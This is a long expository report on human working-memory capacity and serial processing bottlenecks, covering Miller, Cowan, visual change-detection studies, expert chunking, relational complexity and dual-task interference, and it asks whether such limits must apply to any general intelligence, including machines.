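# Does a general intelligence need to be slow? Working-memory limits and serial bottlenecks in humans and machines

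## What the question asks and the terms it needs

When people think about a new problem, they can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind, make deliberate decisions more or less one at a time, and need a noticeable fraction of a second for each decision. Psychologists have studied these limits since the 1950s, and the usual starting point is still George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven". It is harder to determine whether the limits are specific to human brains or apply to any general intelligence, and the answer affects what we should expect of thinking machines.

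To multiply 347 by 682 in their head using the school method, a person works out 347 × 2 = 694, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 600 = 208,200, then adds the three results to get 236,654. Each single-digit multiplication is easy, but while working out 347 × 80, the person has to remember both original numbers, the 694, their place in the calculation and the digit to carry. Most people forget one of these. With pencil and paper, the same person does the same nine single-digit multiplications in the same order and usually gets the right answer.

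Paper relieves the *item limit*, the number of things a person can keep distinct and use at one time. It doesn't remove the *serial bottleneck*, a stage of processing that can handle only one task or thought at a time, because the person still does one small multiplication after another. Three people could avoid this by each working out one row at the same time, so that only the final addition would have to wait. A calculator reduces the *time per step*. It may work through the digits in much the same order as a schoolchild, but it completes each step much faster. Someone who calls a mind "limited" or "slow" could mean any of these, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

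### Chunks, latency and throughput

Working memory is the small store of information that a person can keep available and manipulate while thinking. Psychologists count its contents in chunks, which are groups of elements that memory treats as one item because they are already strongly associated. For most readers of English, the letters C, A, T form one chunk, while T, C, A form three. Someone who knows the date of the Battle of Hastings can hold 1, 0, 6, 6 as one chunk. Because chunks depend on what a person has learned, a capacity of four or seven chunks can cover very different amounts of information.

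Processing is serial when steps follow one another and parallel when they happen at the same time. Its speed can be measured as latency, the time from the start of a task to its result, or as throughput, the amount of work or information handled per unit of time. If three people each do a whole multiplication, throughput triples but latency stays the same. If they share out the rows of a single multiplication, latency also falls. *Superintelligence 5*, notes from a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner than one.

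### A serial process on parallel hardware

The brain is massively parallel. Billions of neurons work simultaneously, and a person can keep their balance, follow a conversation and notice a smell at the same time. The puzzle is why deliberate thought can handle so much less at once than the brain as a whole.

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the influential idea of a global workspace, in which many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness and compete for a limited channel. The content that wins is broadcast to all the other processes. Once a person has recognised a face across the room, for example, the recognition can guide speech, a search through memory and the decision to walk over. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed that neurons with long-range connections carry the broadcast. In their account, when one content gathers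 enough support, its activity sustains itself across the network and suppresses competitors for a while. Baars and Dehaene were both trying to explain consciousness, but this report needs only their claim that the shared channel carries roughly one content at a time, however many processes feed it.

Daniel Dennett gave a related account in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), describing the conscious mind as a serial virtual machine running on the brain's parallel hardware. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, as when a laptop imitates an old games console with very different circuits. Dennett thought that language and culture install much of this serial machine in each person, and that the brain runs it rather inefficiently. If he was right, thinking one step at a time is largely acquired rather than fixed by the brain's neurons alone. He also noted that Alan Turing developed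 his model of serial computation partly by reflecting on how a mathematician works through a problem. The serial design of ordinary computers is therefore poor evidence that thinking has to be serial, since it was partly copied from human thinking.

Something similar applies to cognitive architectures, computer programs that model a whole mind instead of a single skill. Soar and ACT-R are two long-lived examples. Each runs a loop called the cognitive cycle. The program compares its working memory with a large stock of stored rules, many of which may match at once, and selects one action. That action changes working memory, and the next cycle begins. Modellers usually set the cycle at about 50 milliseconds when they want to reproduce human timing, but the computer can run the same loop far faster. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel puts the cognitive cycle first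 among the parts of what he calls the standard model of "human-like" mind. The qualifier matters because the builders of these programs included the rule of one action per cycle partly to match people, so we cannot conclude from them that another kind of mind would need it. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen complain more broadly that most general theories of cognition assume people can do only a few controlled tasks at once, without explaining why.

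### Thinking without a ready procedure

The limits matter most when the thinker has no ready method for solving a problem. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes two ways of solving a Rubik's cube. One uses a gigantic computed lookup table that stores a shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use the other, which takes around 50 moves and relies on a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. A person who picks up the cube for the first time has no such procedure, and must decide what to try, watch what it does and work out what would count as progress.

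The beginner is using *non-algorithmic cognition*, which means thinking about a new problem without a ready procedure for it. Multiplying 347 by 682 does not qualify, because the school method always determines the next step. Both tasks take deliberate control, but the beginner with the cube also has to work out what the next step is.

A computer can do non-algorithmic cognition in the sense used here. A chess program searching through moves in an unfamiliar position follows an algorithm throughout, but it has no ready recipe for winning that position. The term therefore does not imply the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose's claim that human thought goes beyond what any computer could do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose based his argument on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.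 He argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, and concluded that their understanding is not computation. The argument about working memory does not need that conclusion, which most specialists reject.

Among the generally accepted marks of general intelligence, Goertzel lists the ability to handle problems quite different from those a system's creators anticipated and the ability to carry what it has learned from one context to another. He adds that unlimited generality is probably out of reach for anything with finite resources, including people. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about "any general mind" is a claim about any system that copes with novelty about as broadly as people do.

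### The argument in four steps

The argument that a general mind must be narrow, and therefore slow, appears mostly in pieces. Nobody seems to have published it in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. On problems that are new to them, people can handle only a few chunks and make one deliberate decision at a time.
2. These limits follow from what makes thinking general, and not from the properties of neurons.
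3. So any general mind shares them.
4. So any general mind is slow.

*No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, comes closest to a published statement of steps 1 to 3. The title refers to George Miller, who noticed similar limits in very different tasks but was not convinced that the similarity was more than a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues think it is more than that, because the kind of mental code that lets an agent deal with novel things also makes those things easier to confuse with one another, so the agent can process only a few at once. They say this tradeoff applies to "any finite information processing agent", biological or artificial. The abstract of the paper's newest version mentions both the number of tasks a person can perform at once and the number of items a person can hold in mind.

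Even so, each step can fail separately. The opening premise, that people hold only a few chunks in working memory and make one decision at a time, combines two findings that come from different experiments and may have different causes. Frankland and colleagues connect them. They regard serial control as the mind's way of preventing confusion between representations that several tasks share, and so as the purpose of control rather than a defect in it. But someone could accept their explanation of the item limit and still think the serial bottleneck has another cause.

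The inference from people to all general minds also has a gap. Even if every mind must give up some capacity to be general, some may give up much less than humans do. A machine might face the same tradeoff and still have room for forty items where a person has room for four. To conclude that every general mind has a limit near the human one, one needs a reason why the tradeoff should be so steep for all of them.

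The argument so far does not show that a general mind is slow, because it does not establish how long each processing step takes. The tradeoff that Frankland and colleagues describe concerns how many representations an agent can process together, not how long the processing takes. A serial process can still be fast if each step is fast. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 5*, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. If a machine copied human thought exactly, holding the same few chunks and making one decision at a time, and the whole process ran that much faster, it would complete a year of thinking in about three seconds. Real machines may need many more operations per thought than this assumes, so the figure only illustrates how fast a machine could think despite these limits.

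The last step seems more plausible if "slow" has the weaker meaning of slow relative to a mind's own hardware, so that deliberate thinking uses only a small part of what the components could do in parallel. People are certainly slow in this sense, since Scientific American reports that their senses run at about 100 million times the rate of cognition. A machine could use just as small a part of its hardware and still finish long before any human. Whether any solver must take the steps of a hard problem one after another is a separate question, and the answer depends on the problem as well as the mind.

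### Three explanations and what they predict for machines

The answer depends on why people have these limits. Researchers have offered three main kinds of explanation, and only the last supports the conclusion that every general mind has such limits too.

**A shortage of neural resources.** On this view, people hold few items in working memory because storage, processing time, energy or the precision of neural signals is scarce. Griffiths gives the broadest version, deriving much of what is distinctive about human intelligence from limits on time, computation and communication between brains. He stresses that machines need not share these limits. In his example, a system with enough computation could plan all the way to a final goal without breaking the task into subgoals, although using subgoals looks like an obligatory part of intelligence. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems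 alien because no recognisable subgoal seemed to lie behind them. The small size of working memory might likewise be a result of scarcity that people mistake for a feature of intelligence. If this view is right, the limits should recede in machines as engineers add memory and processing power.

The limits may be an evolutionary inheritance. Nervous systems first served to steer bodies, and a body can go in only one direction at a time. Later kinds of thinking may have reused machinery that evolved to choose a single action, and kept its restriction to one choice at a time. Evolution can also change capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute what is unique about human cognition to a genetic increase in the overall capacity to process information and share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. Their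 proposal therefore combines the resource explanation with the evolutionary one. If the limits are inherited, a machine with a different history has no reason to have them, whatever its size. Language models are an imperfect test of this because they learn from text that people wrote and may pick up human habits of thought along with the language. A human-like limit in such a model could be a copy. A system that had learned without human examples would be a better test.

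One explanation is that working-memory limits are a side effect of the ability to generalise. Someone who knows the colour red and knows what "on the left" means can represent a red square on the left without ever having seen one. Reusing a few features in this way makes it possible to represent an enormous number of scenes. But the items within a scene also share those features, so when several coloured squares are in view, it is easy to lose track of which colour was where. Frankland and colleagues build their account on this, and doubt that a shortage of resources could by itself explain such severe limits in a brain that stores so much in long-term memory. Musslick and Cohen make the corresponding case for doing two things at once, where tasks that use the same representations interfere with each other. This explanation leads to the most surprising prediction, that a machine with vast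 memory and many processors should still run into a small item limit when it has to keep track of new combinations of familiar features. Long practice on the same combinations should remove the limit, but the resulting skill would transfer less well to anything else.

The three explanations can all be true, and the item limit and the serial bottleneck may have different causes. A small limit in a small machine would fit all three. A small limit in a very large machine would be evidence against a simple shortage of resources. It would show whether the limit is inherited from people or is a trade-off for generalisation only if the machine had not learned its way of thinking from people.

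## How many items a person can hold in mind

The best-known estimate of how many items a person can hold in mind is seven, from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller based it on two kinds of experiment and spent much of the article explaining why they probably measured different things.

### Miller's two sevens

In an experiment on absolute judgment, a person is given one stimulus at a time and has to say which member of a set it is. Irwin Pollack numbered a set of tones, played them one by one and asked listeners for each tone's number. Listeners never confused the tones when the set contained two or three. They rarely did with four, often did with five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen.

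Miller measured this performance in bits. One bit is enough information to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another, so eight alternatives take three bits. Picking out one of fourteen tones takes about 3.8 bits. Pollack's listeners never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits per answer, the same as if they had sorted the tones perfectly into six classes. Changing the range of pitches made little difference. People who can tell apart five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still fail to tell all ten apart in a single series.

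Other kinds of judgment gave similar results. People could distinguish about five loudnesses, four strengths of salt solution and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer along a line. The measurements Miller collected averaged 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

Memory span is the longest list that a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. It is about seven for decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or about 23 bits in total. If memory were limited by the amount of information, as absolute judgment is, people should be able to hold about 23 bits of anything. That would be 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, at about ten bits each. J. R. M. Hayes tested this and found spans of about nine binary digits and five words. From binary digits to words, the information held rose from 9 bits to about 50, while the number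 of items fell by less than half.

Miller counted absolute judgment in bits and memory span in chunks. The distinction explains how people can remember more by *recoding*, which means grouping items and remembering a name for each group. Sidney Smith taught himself to group binary digits as he heard them and give each group a number, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. After much practice, he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. He was still remembering no more than about a dozen numbers, but each stood for several digits.

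People can identify more stimuli by absolute judgment when the stimuli differ in more ways, but recoding doesn't help. When Pollack and a colleague varied six properties of a sound at once, including its pitch, loudness and location, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 sounds. Because the two limits respond so differently, Miller suspected that the recurring seven was a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", although he said he was withholding judgment. Frankland and colleagues argue instead that the two limits have a common cause.

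### About four, once people cannot rehearse or group

A person who hears a telephone number usually repeats it silently and breaks it into groups, or chunks, of two or three digits. Both habits lengthen the list they can recall, so an ordinary span of seven digits does not measure how many separate chunks they had in mind. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, described Miller's figure of seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. He argued from a wide range of experiments that the real limit is three to five chunks.

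Cowan looked for conditions in which each item was likely to be a single chunk. Experimenters can flash several items at once, too briefly for people to group them. They can read out a long list that stops without warning and ask for the last few items, which makes it hard to plan a grouping. They can also have people repeat a word such as "the" aloud throughout the task, which interferes with silently rehearsing the list. Estimates from such tasks cluster around four chunks. Cowan also noted that mathematical models of problem solving that let the size of working memory vary freely tend to fit best with a value of about four.

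Chen and Cowan later tested whether memory holds a fixed number of chunks by teaching people pairs of words until each pair behaved as a unit. If it does, people should recall as many learned pairs as single words, and so twice as many words. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when people were free to rehearse and had to recall the words in exact order, they did equally well with eight single words and with four pairs, as if the limit were eight words. When order did not count, they did equally well with six single words and with six pairs, as if the limit were six chunks. When Chen and Cowan suppressed rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, regardless of list length or chunk size.

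One task gave limits of eight words, six chunks and three chunks, depending on whether the scoring counted words or chunks and whether people could rehearse. Cowan's figure is best understood as an estimate of how much people can hold without the help of chunking or rehearsal. That makes it more useful than Miller's for comparing different minds, though people constantly use both aids in daily life.

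### Measuring the limit with coloured squares

The standard visual test comes from Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The capacity of visual working memory for features and conjunctions*. A trial takes about three seconds:

1. Several coloured squares appear on a screen for a tenth of a second.
2. The screen goes blank for nine tenths of a second.
3. The squares return, either exactly as before or with one of them in a new colour.
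4. The participant says whether anything changed.

Participants also kept two spoken digits in mind, to stop them from naming the colours to themselves. Accuracy was almost perfect with one to three squares and declined steadily from four to twelve. Guessing alone would give 50%. Extending the first display to half a second did not improve accuracy, so the errors were not due to a lack of time to see all the squares.

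Luck and Vogel then replaced the squares with objects that had several features, such as bars that differed in colour and orientation. According to *Feature bindings endure without attention*, accuracy depended on how many objects people had to remember, not how many features each object had. This held even when each object was a square in two colours. Four objects with four features each were about as easy to remember as four with only one relevant feature. This suggested that visual working memory stores whole objects, and that additional features don't take up more of its capacity.

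That conclusion was too strong. In later experiments of the same type, people did worse when more features of each object mattered. The number of objects also affected performance, so the number of features could not explain the results alone. Chunks may therefore be the right unit to count, even if some take up more working memory than others.

### Turning accuracy into a number of items

Accuracy alone does not show how many squares a person remembered, because someone who remembers nothing will still be right half the time. Cowan's correction for guessing applies when each trial tests memory for a single square. It uses the hit rate H (the proportion of changes that the person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the proportion of unchanged trials on which they report a change).

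Suppose that the display contains N squares and the person remembers K of them. The chance that the test concerns a remembered square is K/N, and in that case they answer correctly. Otherwise they guess, and say "changed" with some probability g. This gives

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and leaves H − F = K/N, so

**K = N(H − F)**

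If a person sees eight squares, detects 70% of the changes and wrongly reports a change on 20% of the unchanged trials, then K = 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. On this model, they remembered four of the squares and guessed "changed" 40% of the time when asked about one of the other four.

The right formula depends on the test. If all eight squares return and any of them may have changed, a person whose four remembered squares still match cannot rule out a change among the rest, so they must guess on every trial where nothing changed. For this case, Harold Pashler's earlier formula divides the result by 1 − F, and the same percentages give 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. K also cannot exceed N, so a test with four squares cannot measure a capacity of six.

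More importantly, the derivation assumes that a person either remembers a square or knows nothing about it. If people instead have a vague memory of all eight squares, the formula will still produce a figure near four. K = 4 therefore summarises performance but does not by itself show that memory has four places.

### Fixed slots or a divisible resource

Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has separate places for items. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, popular models of the 1960s and 1970s explained the limit by the size of one or more short-term stores, while many later models explained it by a fixed amount of general-purpose attention. The current dispute about visual memory is similar. On the slot view, memory has three or four places that each hold one object, and people remember nothing about any object left out. On the resource view, people can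 divide a limited resource among any number of objects, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

Both views predict that people will miss more changes as squares are added. To tell the two views apart, researchers also measure how precisely people remember the colours. Weiwei Zhang and Luck (2008) had people choose the remembered colour of one square from a continuous colour wheel. Some answers were close to the correct colour, while others looked like random guesses. As the display grew from one square to three, the memories became less precise. Between three squares and six, precision stopped falling and random-looking answers became more common, as one would expect if three squares had filled all the slots. To explain the earlier loss of precision, Zhang and Luck suggested that a single square can occupy several slots when others are free.

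Paul Bays and Masud Husain, also in 2008, found that precision declined smoothly, with no such break. They asked people whether an object had moved left or right, or which way it had turned. Precision was already worse with two objects than with one, and it kept falling up to six. People remembered the objects they were about to look at more precisely, and the rest less precisely. A resource that people can divide unequally explains this more easily than a set of identical slots does.

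Much of the argument since then has been about the answers that look random. Kirsten Adam, Edward Vogel and Edward Awh (2017) had people report all six objects in a display, in any order. The early answers were good, but the last ones were often indistinguishable from guesses, as the slot view predicts. A resource theorist can reply that some memories are faint enough to produce the same pattern, but it is hard to say how a memory that faint differs from no memory at all.

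Mark Schurgin, John Wixted and Timothy Brady (2020) questioned whether the random-looking answers come from guessing. On a colour wheel, two colours that are far from the correct one look almost equally unlike it, even if one is much further round. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could fit the whole pattern of errors with a single measure of memory strength and no separate state of guessing. Their result removes much of the support that colour-wheel experiments seemed to give to the idea of slots. The strength of each memory still drops as more objects are added, so the result doesn't show that people can remember an unlimited number of them.

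### How fixed the number is

The number of items a person can hold depends heavily on the type of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of around eight for digits and close to six for concrete words. For visual material, it cites estimates of four to five colours but only one to two shaded cubes. The low estimate for cubes seems to support the resource account, in which each complicated object takes a larger share. Defenders of slots attribute it instead to the similarity between cubes, because a person may remember a cube well enough to know it was there and still miss a change to a similar one. When Awh and colleagues changed a cube into something quite different, such as a Chinese character, the estimates rose to about the level for simple objects.

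Capacity also differs between people, and the two halves of the visual field seem to have partly separate limits. "About four" is therefore an average for simple, easily distinguished items rather than a constant, and a theory that predicted exactly four for every mind would not fit even the findings in people.

The argument about general minds depends only on performance collapsing within a small range of item counts, not on an exact number, and both sides of the dispute accept that it does collapse. They differ on what a larger memory would look like. More slots would let a mind hold more objects at the same quality, while more of a divisible resource would let it hold either more objects or the same few in finer detail. An experimenter who tested for only one of these gains might miss the improvement.

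*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) argues instead that the limit is on memory for bindings, such as which features belong to which item or which word came in which place in a list. Oberauer gave people word lists of different lengths, then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but most errors were confusions with another word from the same list and very few were words that had not been there, so people still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each belonged.

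Oberauer analysed the errors with two models that correspond roughly to the two sides of the slot dispute. One treated memories as either present or absent, and the other treated them as varying in strength. Both models showed that longer lists impaired memory for the bindings but not for the words themselves. This fits the idea that items interfere with one another because they share features or positions. A simple lack of storage space is harder to reconcile with the result, because it should have made people forget some of the words altogether.

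### Seventy-nine digits

Between 1978 and 1980, Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, increased his memory span more than tenfold. The psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained him and called him S.F. in print. In the *Nautilus* article *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes Faloon as a typical student and says that he and Chase wanted to see exactly how someone improves on a memory task.

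Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, report that Faloon's digit span rose from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. His highest span by the end of the experiment was 82. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong.

Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates, remembering 893 as 89.3, the age of a very old man, and 1946 as the year after the Second World War. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that running times eventually made up 62% of these associations and ages another 25%.

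Larger chunks alone cannot explain the result. Seven groups of four digits make only 28, and Faloon ran into trouble at about 18 digits, when he had three or four groups to keep in order. He got past this by planning the list as a hierarchy, with groups of digits inside larger groups. Chase and Ericsson call this a *retrieval structure*, a framework already in long-term memory that a person can attach new material to and later use to recover it. When they showed Faloon one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds if they did not.

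Another trainee's results show how much the structure mattered. She coded digits as dates and times of day but never planned in advance how to group a list. Her span stopped rising at about 18 digits, when she had four independent groups, and she eventually gave up. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's whole system to a second runner, who reached 68 digits (*Skill and Working Memory*, 1982).

After three months of practice, Chase and Ericsson gave Faloon letters of the alphabet instead of digits. His span fell to about six consonants, and none of the improvement carried over. Even with digits, he showed signs of the ordinary limit. He never combined more than five digits into a single association, and after some early trouble with five groups, he never put more than four together at one level of the hierarchy. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term capacity had remained at three or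 four units throughout, while he had learned to store the digits in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly.

Three years later they wrote that working memory itself expands with skill. They had broadened the term to include anything that an expert can retrieve from long-term memory quickly and reliably enough to use in the task, and the evidence did not contradict their earlier conclusion. A digit that Faloon could recover on demand was available to him in practice, even if he had not held it in mind while he heard the rest of the list.

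### Experts at the chessboard

Chess players acquire a similar skill without meaning to train their memories. In experiments reviewed by Chase and Ericsson, masters looked at a position from a game for five to ten seconds and then rebuilt it almost perfectly, while novices could place only three or four pieces. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, players of every level did poorly. Masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, as a reader recognises words, and random positions contain few such groups.

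Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev showed how much people's recall depends on what they think they are looking at. They taught people go and gomoku, which use the same board and black and white stones but have different aims, then asked them to remember a position from each game. The two positions were the same, except that one was rotated 90 degrees and had its colours reversed. When people thought the position came from go, they recalled almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as when they thought it came from gomoku. The reverse was true for the stones that mattered in gomoku.

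In each case the expert has learned a stock of patterns through long practice, and the skill works only where those patterns apply. The skill is evidence against the idea that the human item limit caps how much information a person can use, but its narrowness limits what it can tell us about general thinking. A master shown a random board, or Faloon given consonants, has no learned chunks to use and can handle only a few items, like everyone else.

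### How many variables people can relate

In the experiments described so far, people mostly store items and recall them. Thinking usually requires using several items together, which is harder to do with chunks. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, therefore proposed measuring capacity by the number of variables a person can relate in a single step. "Larger than" relates two things. A proportion, such as 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9, relates four.

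Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake two points above frozen chocolate cake, but fresh carrot cake five points above frozen carrot cake. Freshness then matters more for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference between the flavours is larger for plain cakes than for iced ones, the interaction is three-way. A fourth variable could change that pattern, and a fifth could change it again.

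The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics and had to complete a partial verbal description to match the graphs. Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bars, and each further variable doubled the number.

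More bars and longer sentences could make a problem harder even if people didn't have to relate more variables. To control for this, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. Both sides of each comparison had the same number of bars and about the same amount of text, so they differed mainly in how many variables people had to consider together.

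Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One comment on the four-way problems was that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. The participants were used to reading graphs of such interactions, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, and a less practised group might well have failed with fewer variables.

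### Why relating is harder than storing

Someone who forgets one word from a list of four can still report the other three, but losing track of one variable in a four-way interaction may make the whole answer wrong, because the effect of each variable depends on the others. Solving a problem also requires remembering what part each item plays, a link Oberauer calls a binding. A person who remembers the numbers 10 and 2 from a problem about speed, but not which is the distance and which is the time, cannot tell whether the answer is 5 or 0.2.

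People usually make such problems manageable in one of two ways, which *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation and conceptual chunking. Segmentation means splitting a problem into parts and handling them one at a time. Conceptual chunking means replacing several variables with one. Velocity, for example, is distance divided by time, but a driver can treat it as a single reading on a dial. To work out how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, the driver has to think of it as distance and time again.

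Chunking therefore works well for storage but less well for reasoning, because it hides the relations inside the chunk. Faloon could treat 3492 as one running time because his task never required him to compare the 4 with a digit from another group. Halford's problems required such comparisons, and their design made them hard to divide into smaller problems. The participants had the graphs in front of them, so their difficulty did not come from forgetting the data.

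The experiment does not show that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world, a further claim Halford made in the university's announcement. Mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with five or many more dimensions by applying rules to a few symbols at a time. Likewise, anyone who knows how to calculate a five-way interaction can do it by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting the differences, and so on. Such procedures break the task into easy steps, whereas the participants failed when they had to grasp the relation as a whole.

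Halford's limit of four variables resembles Cowan's limit of four chunks, and one mechanism might well produce both. But nobody has shown that a person who can hold five colours in mind can also reason about five variables, so the match may be a coincidence, as Miller warned about his two sevens.

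## Doing two tasks at once

Someone who can hold four colours in mind might be able to act on all four at once, or on only one at a time. Psychologists test this by timing people's responses as they do two tasks together, using tasks so easy that memory hardly matters. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that many pairs of tasks interfere with each other drastically, even when neither takes much thought and the body could easily do both. This is surprising because people talk while they drive and read on exercise bicycles with little apparent trouble.

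### The delayed second response

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and, a moment later, sees a letter. They name the tone's pitch aloud and press the key that matches the letter. The experimenter varies the gap between the two stimuli and measures each reaction time from its own stimulus. The first reaction time often stays about the same whatever the gap. The second increases as the gap shrinks, and at short gaps, shortening the gap by 10 milliseconds (ms) can add nearly 10 ms to it. The person cannot respond to the second stimulus until a certain time after the first stimulus, however early the second arrives.

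C. W. Telford reported this effect in 1931 and named it the *psychological refractory period*, after the brief period in which a neuron that has just fired will not normally fire again. The comparison is loose, because the neuron does not respond to an ordinary stimulus at all during that period, whereas a person responds late.

The delay occurs even when the two tasks use different parts of the body or different senses. Researchers have found it when people combine a hand movement with an eye movement, a spoken word or a foot press, and when one stimulus is a sound and the other a light. It also persists when the gap between the stimuli is the same on every trial, so surprise does not explain it. But when people can ignore the first stimulus, they respond to the second with hardly any delay, which suggests that the delay comes from having to respond to the first stimulus and not just from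 seeing or hearing it.

### Where the queue forms

Pashler divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and making the movement. On his *central-bottleneck* model, people can perceive the stimulus or make the movement for one task while they work on the other, but they can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose that perception takes 100 ms, choosing a response takes 200 ms and the movement takes 100 ms, so that each task takes 400 ms alone. If the second stimulus appears 50 ms after the first, events unfold as follows:

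1. The person has perceived the first stimulus by 100 ms, and chooses the first response between 100 and 300 ms.
2. They have perceived the second stimulus by 150 ms, but must wait until 300 ms before they can start choosing a response to it.
3. They choose the second response between 300 and 500 ms, and complete it at 600 ms.

Since the second stimulus appeared at 50 ms, the second reaction time is 550 ms instead of 400. If the gap is 200 ms, the person finishes perceiving the second stimulus at 300 ms, just as the first choice ends. Nothing has to wait, and the second response takes the usual 400 ms. For any gap of *g* milliseconds up to 200,

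**second reaction time = 400 + (200 − *g*)**

and for longer gaps it stays at 400. Even at 200 ms the two tasks overlap, because the person is still making the first movement while choosing the second response. The model therefore allows people to do two things at once, as long as they are not choosing both responses.

The model also predicts what happens when one stage takes longer. Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with a single teller. A customer who is slow at the window delays everyone behind, but one who is slow to count the money afterwards delays nobody else. A customer who is still waiting in line can fill in a deposit slip slowly without being served any later. The table gives the reaction times, in milliseconds, when one stage of the example takes 50 ms longer.

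| Stage that takes 50 ms longer | First response | Second response, 50 ms gap | Second response, 200 ms gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 550 | 400 |
| Choosing the first response | 450 | 600 | 450 |
| Making the first movement | 450 | 550 | 400 |
| Perceiving the second stimulus | 400 | 550 | 450 |
| Choosing the second response | 400 | 600 | 450 |

The fourth row has the most distinctive prediction. If the second stimulus is harder to perceive, people should respond more slowly at long gaps but not at short ones, when they would have been waiting anyway. Several experiments have confirmed that a faint second stimulus slows people less when the gap is short. Making the second choice harder should instead add the same delay at every gap. In an experiment by Robert McCann and James Johnston, people pressed keys in response to shapes of different sizes. When the sizes were assigned to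 the keys in a shuffled order instead of in order of size, people took about 60 ms longer, whether the gap was short or long.

The prediction about the first movement is nearly right. Pashler and a colleague had people make either one keypress or three in the first task. Making three took 489 ms longer but delayed the second response, which was spoken, by only 64 ms. The model predicts no delay. To explain the 64 ms, Pashler suggests that people occasionally have to correct a sequence of keypresses, which briefly occupies the bottleneck again.

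The bottleneck limits throughput as well as latency. If stimuli keep coming and the person can look ahead, the times in the example allow one response every 200 ms, although each still takes 400 ms or more from stimulus to movement. Pashler tested this with runs of ten letters. People responded faster when they could see the next letter before responding to the current one. With preview, making the letters harder to perceive no longer slowed the run, but making the responses harder to choose slowed it as much as it did without preview. The same rule linked letters to keys throughout, so the bottleneck does not arise only from switching between rules.

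The bottleneck affects other mental operations besides choosing a keypress. Recalling the second word of a learned pair has to wait for the first task, and so does mentally rotating a letter to see whether it is a mirror image. Recognising a familiar object or searching for a known target does not have to wait, and apparently neither does storing an unfamiliar visual pattern in short-term memory. This last result suggests that people can fill their visual short-term memory, which holds only a few items, while the bottleneck is busy with another task. If so, the item limit and the serial bottleneck are at least partly separate, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

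The experiments also show that the bottleneck occurs even when people are following an algorithm. The experimenter tells participants which response goes with each stimulus, so they have a complete procedure, but they still choose one response at a time.

### Sharing capacity or choosing to wait

An older and perhaps more intuitive explanation is that people divide a limited mental capacity between tasks. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* explains that capacity-sharing models usually put the limit at the same stage as the bottleneck model. Under these models, however, people can work on both choices at once, but more slowly on each.

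The two models are hard to distinguish by the delay alone. Suppose the gap is again 50 ms, and people can split their capacity equally without wasting any. They work on the first choice alone from 100 to 150 ms, which leaves three quarters of it to do. At half speed, they finish it at 450 ms. By then they have also done three quarters of the second choice, which they finish at full speed by 500 ms. The second response comes at 600 ms, the same as with a bottleneck, but the first comes at 550 ms instead of 400.

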